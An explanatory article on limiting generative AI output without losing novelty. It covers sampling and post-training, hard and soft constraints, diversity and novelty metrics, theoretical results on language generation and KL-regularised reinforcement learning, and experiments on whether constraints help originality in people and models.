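# Constraining generative AI systems without losing novelty

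## Constraints, novelty and how both are measured

A generative AI system produces new material, such as text, images or program code, in response to a request. The people who build and use these systems nearly always want to limit the output. For example, software that reads the output needs a fixed format, and a publisher of bedtime stories needs to keep out anything frightening. But a system that has stopped producing bad outputs may also produce good ones that all resemble each other or existing work. Any limit therefore raises the questions of whether the outputs obey it and whether any of them are still original. Most of the research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots.

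### Language models and their training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. It produces a whole reply by repeating this step, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, as stated in the *Definitions* of the RLHF Book (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If "Once" has probability 0.5 as an opening, "upon" 0.9 after it and "a" 0.98 after that, then "Once upon a" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.44. The set of all possible texts, with the probability of each, is the model's output space. Constraining a model means changing that space.

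In sampling, the software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before each draw, a setting called temperature (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a story's next word is "fox" with probability 0.8 and "heron" with probability 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 lowers heron's to about 0.06, and 2 raises it to 0.33. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Raising the temperature is a crude way to add variety because it makes unusual words more likely whether they are good or bad.

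A base model has only learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books and code, so it continues a user's text when the user might want an answer. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that begins "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, which had further training, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

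That further training is called post-training, and it has several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. In preference optimisation, they collect pairs of replies to the same request, mark the better one, and train the model to make it more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that scored well. KL divergence measures how far post-training has moved the model. It is the average, over texts the new model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each text's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the score to limit how far training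 for high scores moves the model.

### Removing outputs and reweighting them

Suppose a story generator for children answers a request with one of four stories, whose probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the 30% story contains a gory wolf attack. One remedy is to set the gory story's probability to zero and rescale the others to 57%, 29% and 14%. This gives the exact conditional distribution, which is the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, with their relative odds (here 4:2:1) unchanged. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that among all distributions that never break the rule, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The divergence depends only on the total probability the base model gives to valid outputs. If that probability is 70%, the divergence is log₂(1/0.7), or about half a bit, and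 if it is 1%, the divergence is 6.6 bits. If it is zero, the conditional distribution does not exist, which is why *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) requires the base model to have some chance of writing a valid text.

The other remedy, reweighting, multiplies the probability of every acceptable story by some factor and then rescales. A factor of 2.7 leaves the gory story at 14%, and a factor of 55 leaves it at 0.8%, but no factor takes it to zero. Kruszewski and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a distribution of exactly this form, and that the factor grows as the penalty shrinks. The three good stories keep their 4:2:1 odds in this target distribution too. They attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches the target. Training penalises a model heavily for putting probability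 on bad outputs but hardly at all for neglecting good ones, so the model can settle on the 40% story and drop the other two.

Removal gives a hard constraint, which makes forbidden outputs impossible, while reweighting gives a soft constraint, which makes them less likely. (*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead uses "soft constraint" for a graded hint, such as the share of tests that a program passes so far.) Even where safety seems to call for a hard constraint, a rule can be hard only if software can decide without error whether a text breaks it. Software can do this for a ban on a particular phrase, but not for a rule about tone. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example "he's got some attitude!", whose snark isn't in any particular token. Software can't check a rule like "not frightening to a six-year-old" without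 error either.

### Five places to put a limit

Grammar-constrained decoding is the standard example of a hard constraint. Developers write a formal grammar for the story generator, such as one requiring a title followed by exactly five paragraphs. The decoder, the software that draws each token, then blocks every token that would break the grammar. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes this as a set of valid next tokens at each point in the text. This grammar fixes the number of paragraphs but doesn't constrain the story's content, including the wolf.

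They can also limit the generator's knowledge by training it on a curated source, such as two thousand approved picture books, or by having it consult that collection as it writes. A third place is the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally before producing each token. Developers can make gentle wording more likely by adding a steering vector, a direction that separates gentle passages from menacing ones. Persona conditioning needs no access to the network's internals, because developers only add a line before the child's request telling the model that it is a kind grandmother reciting bedtime stories. In post-training, developers can reward gentle stories and polite refusals of gore, which changes the model's weights, so the constraint applies whatever the later prompt.

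These last four are soft in nearly every form. Approved books contain wolves, teeth and red cloaks, which a model can recombine into something no editor approved.

### Creativity inside a bounded space

Whether a constrained system can still be creative depends on how creativity is defined. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines it as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and describes three forms. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when Shakespeare describes sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Exploratory creativity produces ideas within a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking whose generative rules, mostly unstated, determine what belongs to it. Transformational creativity changes those rules. For example, chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Kekulé proposed that benzene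 was a ring, which led to a whole branch of chemistry. Boden concedes that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred, since even a trivial rule change permits something new.

Exploration is the kind of creativity that matters for a constrained generator, because the model can't change its decoder's grammar but may still find plenty that is new within it. How much it can find depends on the space the grammar allows. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden contrasts noughts-and-crosses, where players have long since made every possible move, with chess, sonnets and fugues. How much a rule forbids is therefore a poor guide to how much it limits novelty, since the sonnet form excludes almost everything anyone could write and still leaves more poems than anyone will read.

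Liu and Tatar (2026), in *Grounding Machine Creativity in Game Design Knowledge Representations*, apply the idea to language models, treating constraints as the limits of the space where creativity takes place. Two small open models made 4,160 attempts to write scripts that would set up simple games in Unity, a commercial game engine, and none of the scripts compiled. A huge number of working games are possible, but neither model produced one, so there were no games to assess for originality.

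### Novelty, diversity and quality

Novelty is how much an output differs from a reference set of existing work. Diversity is how much a system's outputs for the same request differ from one another. Quality is how well an output serves its purpose. A generator that returns a different Grimm tale each time is diverse, but its stories aren't novel. If it instead returned the same good new story every time, its output would be novel but not diverse. A generator of random letters produces novel and diverse output that serves no purpose.

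Whether an idea is novel depends on whom it is new to. Boden separates ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new to history. *A General Framework for Describing Creative Agents* (Velardo and Vallati, 2016) formalises the first kind in a model where a system assesses an artefact's novelty by comparing it with a memory of those it has already observed. The same story can therefore be novel compared with two thousand picture books but not compared with everything in a public library.

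Measuring diversity also requires checking quality, because errors are varied. A model that gives sixteen different wrong answers looks more diverse than one that gives the right answer sixteen times. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that only diversity among correct outputs should count. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measure diversity both among all outputs and among correct outputs alone. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the diversity that post-training removed was also missing among the correct outputs. On programming problems the figure was 38%, and the rest of the lost diversity was mostly mistakes the model no longer made.

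### The measures and what they miss

Compliance is easier to measure than variety, which has no agreed metric. Researchers score compliance by the share of outputs that obey the rule or, when someone is trying to break it, by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a forbidden output.

The oldest approach counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, and divides the number of different ones by the total. "The fox ran home" and "The fox ran away" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, for a score of 0.67. "The fox ran home" and "A vixen hurried back" score 1, the maximum, though they report much the same event. Because n-gram scores ignore meaning, they can lead to the opposite conclusion from scores that measure it. Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version on creative-writing prompts. They found that the wording became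 more varied, with a refined n-gram score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, while the stories became less varied, with a score based on meaning falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

That second score was mean pairwise embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the distances between three stories are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.6. One problem with this score is that it has a ceiling, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) show in *The Vendi Score*. If a large batch contains equal numbers of copies of k unrelated stories, a random pair differs with probability 1 − 1/k. That probability is 0.5 for two stories, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of distinct stories raises the score less.

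*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets that differed in one respect at a time: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its average agreement with the true ordering fell by about half on Wikipedia sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and summarises its structure, performed best overall. Results also varied with the embedding model, and the test covered only single sentences, so the ranking of measures may not carry over to whole stories.

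Embedding measures can mistake differences in style for differences in content. In a pilot for Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026), an embedding measure identified the model ernie-4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but the distance came from its long-winded answers and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, it fell in the more conformist half of the models.

Parikh's alternative is surprisal, which is −log₂ p bits for an answer of probability p. An answer that comes up 94% of the time carries 0.09 bits, and one that comes up 2% of the time carries 5.6. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) reports that "oak" made up 94% of the models' answers to a request for a tree. Dozens of models had converged on the same word, an example of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many would be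 valid.

Parikh scores each model against the pooled answers of all the others, so this form of surprisal measures novelty relative to that pool, and a different pool would give different scores. It does not measure diversity. Asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, which is unusual but not varied. Surprisal does not measure quality either. Phi-4 had the highest score of the 105 models, at 5.3 bits, but of the 22 answers that only it gave, 15 were valid and most of the others did not fit the category, such as "barometer" for weather. Exact matching also works only for very short answers, because almost every full-length story is unique. The method does not need a judge, which Parikh considers an advantage because language models that grade other models' work tend to prefer the typical answer.

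Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score estimates how many distinct outputs a batch contains. The calculation starts with a table of similarities between every pair of outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. It divides the table by the number of outputs, finds the eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how the similarities cluster, and that here sum to one), computes their entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, and raises e to that power. If four stories form two identical pairs, and the pairs are unrelated to each other, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is ln 2, and the score is 2. Four unrelated stories score 4, and four copies of one story score 1. Three copies of one story and one unrelated story score about 1.75, because the score also falls when the outputs are unevenly divided among the distinct stories.

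This makes the score easy to interpret, and unlike the pairwise average, it has no fixed ceiling, although a batch of four can never score above 4. The score still depends on similarities, which usually come from embeddings and share their faults. Friedman and Dieng say the score should be used alongside a separate measure of quality. It also needs a measure of novelty, because a generator that alternates between two Grimm tales scores 2, the same as one that alternates between two tales it invented.

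## Mathematical results on validity and variety

The measures above describe what a particular system produces. Mathematical results address what any system could achieve and whether obeying a rule must make its output less varied. The answer depends largely on whether the system has the rule in a form that software can check or must infer it from examples.

### A limit on combining quality with novelty

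Lav Varshney, an engineer then at the University of Illinois, studied systems that combine familiar elements, as a cook combines ingredients. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) derives a limit on how novel their output can be if it must also be good. Varshney measures novelty as Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence between the distribution of existing work and the same distribution with the new item added. In a cookbook of nine different recipes, for example, each recipe has a share of one ninth. Adding a tenth, different recipe cuts each of those shares to one tenth, which gives a surprise of log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits. Adding a second copy of one of the nine instead gives only 0.04 bits.

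Varshney's limit resembles the capacity-cost relationship in information theory, which gives the most information a channel can carry within a budget, such as a radio transmitter's power. Novelty replaces information, and the quality requirement replaces the budget. A stricter requirement lowers the novelty a system can reach. A more mature field also lowers it, because one new item hardly shifts a large body of work. A recipe added to a cookbook of 999 scores 0.0014 bits, however original it is. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) treats this as a defect of the measure and recommends alternatives such as surprisal. The defect matters for language models because developers train them on a large part of everything ever written.

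Varshney and Varshney's two-page paper, *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (2023), extends the limit to safety. The limit is the outer edge of the region of achievable combinations of quality and novelty. Safety adds a constraint on what a system may produce, which shrinks this region and makes creativity harder.

The best item in a smaller set can't be better than the best item in the larger one, but it can be as good. The argument therefore holds only if safety excludes some items on the edge, which are the most novel ones at their level of quality. If the gory wolf story was duller and more derivative than the other three, removing it leaves the edge unchanged. Safety and quality are also separate requirements in the argument. For a publisher of bedtime stories, a terrifying story is already a bad one, so a safety rule removes little that the quality requirement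 hadn't already removed. Varshney and Varshney don't estimate how much the region shrinks.

The edge also describes an optimal system. Varshney and Varshney acknowledge that people are often more creative under constraints, which they attribute to how people compute rather than to the statistics of what is possible. The same could be true of a language model that keeps giving the same few answers. It operates well inside the edge, and a rule against its most common answer might move it closer. Varshney and Varshney aren't troubled by the trade-off, because they expect that applications needing safety, such as writing boilerplate, mostly don't need creativity, and that poetry needs creativity but mostly not safety. However, some applications, such as a story generator for children, need both.

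### Generating from an unknown language

Suppose an editor approves picture books one by one without stating the standard, and a system has to write new stories that the editor would approve. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this kind of task as a game between an adversary and a learner. A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, and the learner has a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string of its own and isn't told whether it belongs to the target. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, every string it outputs belongs to the target and hasn't yet been revealed by the adversary. It can test whether a string belongs to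 any given candidate, but it can't test whether a string belongs to the target because it doesn't know which candidate that is.

Mark Gold introduced an older version of the game in 1967, in which the learner had to name the target. Gold and Dana Angluin, who analysed it further, showed that no learner can do this for most interesting lists of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating is easier, and that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. Suppose the candidates are the set of all strings and the set of strings with an even number of letters. After a thousand even-length strings, the learner still can't tell which is the target, but another even-length string is valid either way.

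Their algorithm applies the same caution to infinite lists. It keeps a chain of candidates that fit everything revealed so far, each contained in the one before, and moves down the chain. Eventually it reaches a candidate that equals the target or lies inside it, and it makes no errors after that because every later candidate also lies inside the target. But the algorithm cannot detect this, so it keeps moving to smaller sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan liken its early errors to hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods, and its later narrowing to mode collapse.

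They left open whether a better learner could avoid the narrowing. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that none can, if breadth means covering everything. In their version, the examples are random draws from the target, and the learner builds a generator whose possible outputs must eventually be exactly the target's unseen strings. The core of the proof is that the learner could use such a generator to identify the target, which Gold and Angluin had ruled out. The learner would compare the generator's possible outputs with each candidate on the first hundred strings, then the first thousand, and so on, each time naming the first candidate that matched, and would eventually settle on the target.

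This comparison requires software that can decide whether the generator could ever output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such software exists for any system that writes one token at a time, including language models, and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) later gave results without this requirement. Asking for slightly less breadth doesn't help much, because a generator that stops changing after enough examples still fails on these lists even if it is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings.

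The definition of breadth is unusual, however, because it counts a string as a possible output if its probability is above zero. An ordinary language model gives every token some probability at every step, unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones. By this definition the model has complete breadth but fails on validity, and it would fail even if only one in a trillion of its texts were invalid. The theorem rules out combining perfect validity with complete breadth, but it sets no minimum on how far a model must fall short.

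Examples marked as invalid change the result. With the two candidates above, a single invalid odd-length string identifies the target. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner with both valid and invalid examples can achieve validity and full breadth for every countable list (one whose members can be numbered). They suggest that human feedback in post-training could supply the invalid examples. But the theorem applies to an endless supply of examples, whereas developers collect a finite number, and models have often lost variety in post-training.

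### How much of the target a learner can cover

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, required the learner to output only a fraction of the target's strings instead of all of them. They put the strings in a fixed order and measure what share of the first N the learner ever outputs, as N grows. With Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, this share can fall to zero. Kleinberg and Wei found another algorithm that also stops making errors but always covers at least a fixed positive share. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) showed that the best share a learner can guarantee is one half.

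That ceiling exists because the two players take turns and a string that the adversary reveals first no longer counts for the learner. The adversary can therefore claim about half of the strings even against a learner that knows the target. By this measure, having to learn the boundary does not reduce the guaranteed breadth. But if the adversary only ever reveals a fraction of the target, the guarantee falls to half of that fraction. For example, a system whose approved picture books cover a tenth of what the editor would accept would be guaranteed to cover a twentieth.

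The positive results set no limit on how many examples a learner needs. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (2026) shows that this number can be infeasibly large even for regular languages, the simple patterns that a text editor's search can match.

An average over a long list can also hide gaps. A learner could cover half the strings while skipping positions 100 to 110, 10,000 to 10,100, 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 and so on. These gaps grow without limit but make up a shrinking share of the list. If neighbouring strings have similar content, one gap might contain every story set at sea. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that, for some lists of candidates, any learner that stops making errors must leave gaps like these.

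*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) determines exactly how severe the unavoidable gaps in coverage are. It measures coverage by lower Banach density, the share that a learner covers in the worst region as the regions grow. When the strings lie along a line, the best guarantee for a target can be anything from zero to one half, depending on how the other candidates nest inside it. A single learner can achieve the best guarantee for every target.

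That stops being true when each string is a point in a space of two or more dimensions, as in an embedding. The best guarantee for one target may then require a worse guarantee for another, so the learner's designer has to decide which targets matter most. If the regions can be arbitrarily long and thin, coverage of the worst one can be zero even when the learner knows the target completely. Kleinberg and Wei therefore exclude regions that contain too few of the target's strings for their size when they work out which combinations of guarantees are possible.

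All of these learners must eventually stop making errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) requires learners to achieve breadth on a schedule, and finds that they can do so if they are allowed rare errors, but generally not if they must never err. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) identifies lists of candidates for which a higher error rate gives no extra breadth. A soft constraint can therefore preserve variety that a hard one would rule out, but only for some targets.

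### Rules that software can check

The learner has difficulty because it cannot test a string against the target. Developers who write a formal grammar can, because the grammar is the target and a parser can test any string against it. The impossibility results therefore don't apply to a simple program that goes through all strings in order of length and outputs only those the parser accepts. Such a program would eventually output every valid string and no invalid ones.

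Developers can do much the same with a language model by drawing complete texts and discarding the invalid ones, which leaves texts that follow the exact conditional distribution. This is slow when valid texts are rare. If one text in a hundred is valid, the software needs a hundred draws on average for each text it keeps. Blocking bad tokens during generation is faster but can distort the relative probabilities of valid texts, for reasons unrelated to these theorems.

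The theorems apply to a rule such as "not frightening to a six-year-old", which developers can illustrate but can't write down. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds safety to the game and proves that safe identification is also impossible. Developers often train a classifier on examples of such a rule and block whatever it rejects. That turns the rule into one that software can check, and a generator can satisfy the classifier perfectly without losing any text the classifier accepts. But the classifier is a guess at the editor's standard, based on examples. It may be too lenient or too strict, and the generator will repeat its errors.

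### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims at

Developers also impose rules of this kind through reinforcement learning, where a score takes the place of a yes-or-no test. Let p_ref(x) be the probability that the model gives text x before this training, and r(x) the score, or reward, for x. Training looks for the distribution p with the highest average reward after subtracting β times its KL divergence from p_ref:

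J(p) = Σ p(x) [ r(x) − β ln( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) ]

The best distribution has an exact formula. Define

p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β ln Z. Putting this into the first equation cancels p_ref and leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*)

an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. J is therefore highest when p equals p*.

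To compare two texts, divide one probability by the other, so that Z drops out:

p*(x) / p*(y) = [ p_ref(x) / p_ref(y) ] × exp( (r(x) − r(y)) / β )

If two texts get the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as before training. If one gets 1 less and β is 0.1, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the children's story generator gets a reward of 1 for each of its three gentle stories and 0 for the gory one. With the same β, the probability of the gory story falls from 30% to about 0.002%, but not to zero.

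*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because it keeps any output's probability from reaching zero. The proof is correct if a model counts as collapsed only when some outputs have become impossible. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether all the high-reward outputs have high probability, which is closer to what a user would notice. They conclude that under common settings the target p* is itself narrow, so even perfect training would produce a model with little variety.

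One reason is that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers that were equally likely before training and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, training makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. So if a grader gives one good story 0.9 and another 0.8, the trained model will in effect never produce the second.

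Equal rewards avoid this but preserve any imbalance the model already had. If the model gave one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, p* does too, at any value of β. A rare answer can become more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher, and β determines how much higher it must be. In one of their simulations, an answer with a probability of 1.7% had a reward of 0.75, and another with a probability of 0.26% had a reward of 1. The formula implies that the second should become more likely than the first once β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation the order switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

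A trained model may collapse further than its narrow target requires, dropping good stories that the target keeps. One cause is the lopsided penalty that Kruszewski and colleagues describe. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another, which affects models that cannot reach the target exactly. Suppose the story generator can only end up in one of two states. In the first, it produces all three gentle stories in a 4:2:1 ratio but produces the gory one 1% of the time. In the second, it always produces the 40% story. The first has an average reward of 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and the second has a reward of 1 and a divergence of 0.92. At a β of 0.1, the varied model scores higher, by 0.96 to 0.91. At a β of 0.01, the repetitive model scores higher, by 0.991 to 0.987, because the penalty for losing the other two stories is now smaller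 than the reward gained from the last 1% of compliance.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the reward term, and the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Average reward is the same whether a model always tells one perfect story or varies among three, so the reward term does not favour keeping all three.

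GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target becomes broad. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks a likely output as the anchor from those whose rewards pass a threshold, then raises the rewards of the others in that group by just enough to cancel their lower starting probabilities. With β at 0.1 and the 40% story as the anchor, the 20% story gets an extra 0.07 and the 10% story an extra 0.14. Each of the three then has a probability of about a third in the new target. In tests on language models and on models that design molecules, the method improved quality and diversity. However, it equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, so a plot that the model can word in a thousand acceptable ways still gets a thousand times the probability of a plot that it can word in only one.

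## Behavioural experiments on whether constraints help originality

Writers and artists often say that limits make them more inventive. Dr. Seuss wrote *Green Eggs and Ham* after his publisher challenged him to write a children's story using no more than 50 different words. A limit can only shrink the set of possible outputs, but it may also change which of them people consider. Experiments can test whether limits help originality by giving people or models the same task with and without a limit.

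### Writers and designers

For *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (2016), Haught-Tromp asked 64 students to write two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". In one block of trials, each rhyme had to contain a noun supplied by the experimenter, such as "dog" or "harp", and in the other the students could write what they liked. Three judges who knew neither the hypothesis nor the conditions scored each rhyme for creativity from 1 to 10. Rhymes with an imposed noun averaged 5.18 and free rhymes 4.29, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. In a second experiment, 48 students listed their own nouns first and then had to use them. Rhymes with these nouns averaged 5.13 and free rhymes 4.36.

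The judges may have rewarded the odd noun itself, since a harp is unusual in a birthday rhyme, but the order of the blocks suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In the first experiment, students who had already done the constrained block averaged 4.80 on their free rhymes, against 3.83 for students who started with the free ones. Ordinary practice doesn't explain the difference, because the constrained rhymes scored about the same whether they came first or second. Haught-Tromp suggests that students who had worked within a limit went on to look for limits of their own. But all the participants were students at one university doing one small task, and a single creativity score mixes novelty with quality.

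The proposed mechanism is that people recall the strongest associations first. "Happy birthday" brings up cake, candles and gifts, which lead to clichés, and many writers stop there. A noun like "frog" doesn't fit the ready-made rhyme, so the writer has to keep searching. Haught (2015), in *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production*, used the same reasoning to predict that line drawings would prompt more creative sentences than nouns, because a drawing specifies more than a word. Two experiments confirmed the prediction.

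Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019), in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, reviewed 145 studies from management and related fields. They distinguish limits on inputs (such as time and money), on the process people must follow, and on what the output must contain or achieve. Most limits on generative models resemble the last kind. They propose that creativity rises and then falls as limits tighten. With no limits, people take the "path of least resistance" and choose the most obvious solution. Moderate limits push them to look beyond it, but very strict ones leave too few elements to combine in new ways.

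Support for this curve is uneven. Several studies found an inverted U for time pressure and for spare resources. For limits on the output, Acar and colleagues cite only two qualitative case studies, of an engineering design process and of research and development teams. They do cite Moreau and Dahl's work on product design, in which requirements made people less likely to suggest only the most obvious solutions. The curve is also hard to refute, because almost any finding fits it unless someone predicts where the peak lies. Acar and colleagues use it to reconcile positive, negative and null results, which could each come from a different part of the curve. Haught-Tromp's experiments can't locate a peak because they compared one required noun with none.

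### Adding requirements to a model's task

Researchers can give a model many more requirements than a student would tolerate. In *CS4*, Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a short story and up to 39 requirements for it. Smaller models then revised the story to meet 7, 15, 23, 31 or all 39 of them. GPT-3.5 judged how coherent each revision was and what share of the requirements it met. As the number of requirements rose from 7 to 39, the product of the two scores fell from 0.67 to 0.37 for LLaMA-2 and from 0.63 to 0.48 for Gemma. Diversity barely changed for most models.

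Atmakuru and colleagues treat a smaller fall as a sign of creativity. A model can answer a request for a dragon story by lightly altering one from its training data, but it's unlikely to have seen a story that meets 39 particular requirements. This test is indirect, and they concede that a model could be original but bad at following instructions. They didn't compare the stories with the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the requirements made the stories more novel. Each model also revised a story GPT-4 had written, which left limited room for a new direction.

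A method called denial prompting comes closer to the human mechanism because it bans whatever the model did first. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, took 199 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. GPT-4 solved a problem, then identified the techniques in its solution, such as a loop or a particular data structure. The software banned one of them at random and asked for another solution, up to five times. To measure novelty, Lu and colleagues counted the share of techniques in each program that did not appear in any of 30 human solutions to the same problem. The results for GPT-4 were:

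| Banned techniques | Programs obeying all bans | Correct and obeying all bans | Share of techniques new to the human set | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 0% | 15.3% | 0% |

The first ban more than doubled novelty and halved the share of programs that worked and obeyed the rule. The combined score, which counts new techniques only in programs that did both, rose from 1.0% to 1.4% with one ban and then fell to zero. These scores form an inverted U, but the rise depends on a handful of programs. Most of the added novelty was in programs that failed. GPT-4 solved only about a sixth of these easy problems with no ban, so the table is weak evidence of how quickly today's much stronger models would lose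 correctness.

More requirements don't always make a task harder. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports that models met a target for drug-likeness more often when the prompt also asked for related properties, such as absorption in the gut. This is probably because the properties depend on one another, so molecules that meet the extra requirements are more likely to meet the drug-likeness target too. This is an improvement in quality, but the extra requirements could also narrow the range of molecules.

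A trivial requirement can reduce variety. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared ten prompts that asked models for creative uses of an object. The prompt that banned titles and colons produced significantly less diverse and less unusual answers than the other nine. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the answers' shared layout can affect embedding measures.

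In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) tested whether requirements reduce novelty less as models grow. They trained small models on an artificial network of concepts joined by labelled links. Each model then had to connect two concepts by a path that included certain labels and avoided others. A path counted as more novel if it was longer and used rarer labels, and as useful only if it met every requirement. Novelty fell as requirements increased, both in models with 1 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and in those with 10 million and 100 million.

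Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the trade-off casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of current language models. That goes well beyond the evidence, since their largest model is a tiny fraction of the size of a modern chatbot and had learned only an artificial network. The decline may also have occurred because the requirements left fewer novel paths to find. It would be a weakness of the models only if they failed to find the paths that remained.

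### Typical answers in people and in models

Constraints can help a model in the way they help people only if the model overuses typical answers and is able to produce better ones. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found both in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published human poems. Yet every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words across its poems.

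Fixed poetic forms didn't reliably make the models' poems more varied. Matthews and Hamilton measured how many content words pairs of poems on the same topic shared. Of the 15 forms, haiku overlapped most and couplets least, although both have strict rules. Rules about syllables and rhyme still allow stock vocabulary, and every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

A rule that removes the typical answer is different because it makes every other answer more likely. If a model named "oak" 94% of the time, as in Parikh's study, and software removed that answer, every other tree would become about 17 times as likely. A person would have to search harder for another answer, but for the model the increase is simple arithmetic. The model may still give the second most typical answer, however, and GPT-4's compliance rates show that asking for the ban in a prompt is less reliable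 than enforcing it.

Random material can also shift a model away from its usual answers. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) put an unrelated word before questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and asked each question 100 times. The median number of different answers rose from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding more words gave no significant further gain. Agrawal and Goyal report that meaningless strings of letters worked too, which would suggest that the model doesn't need the associations a noun gives a human writer. However, their figures for the strings are identical to those for the words, so one table may contain a copying error.

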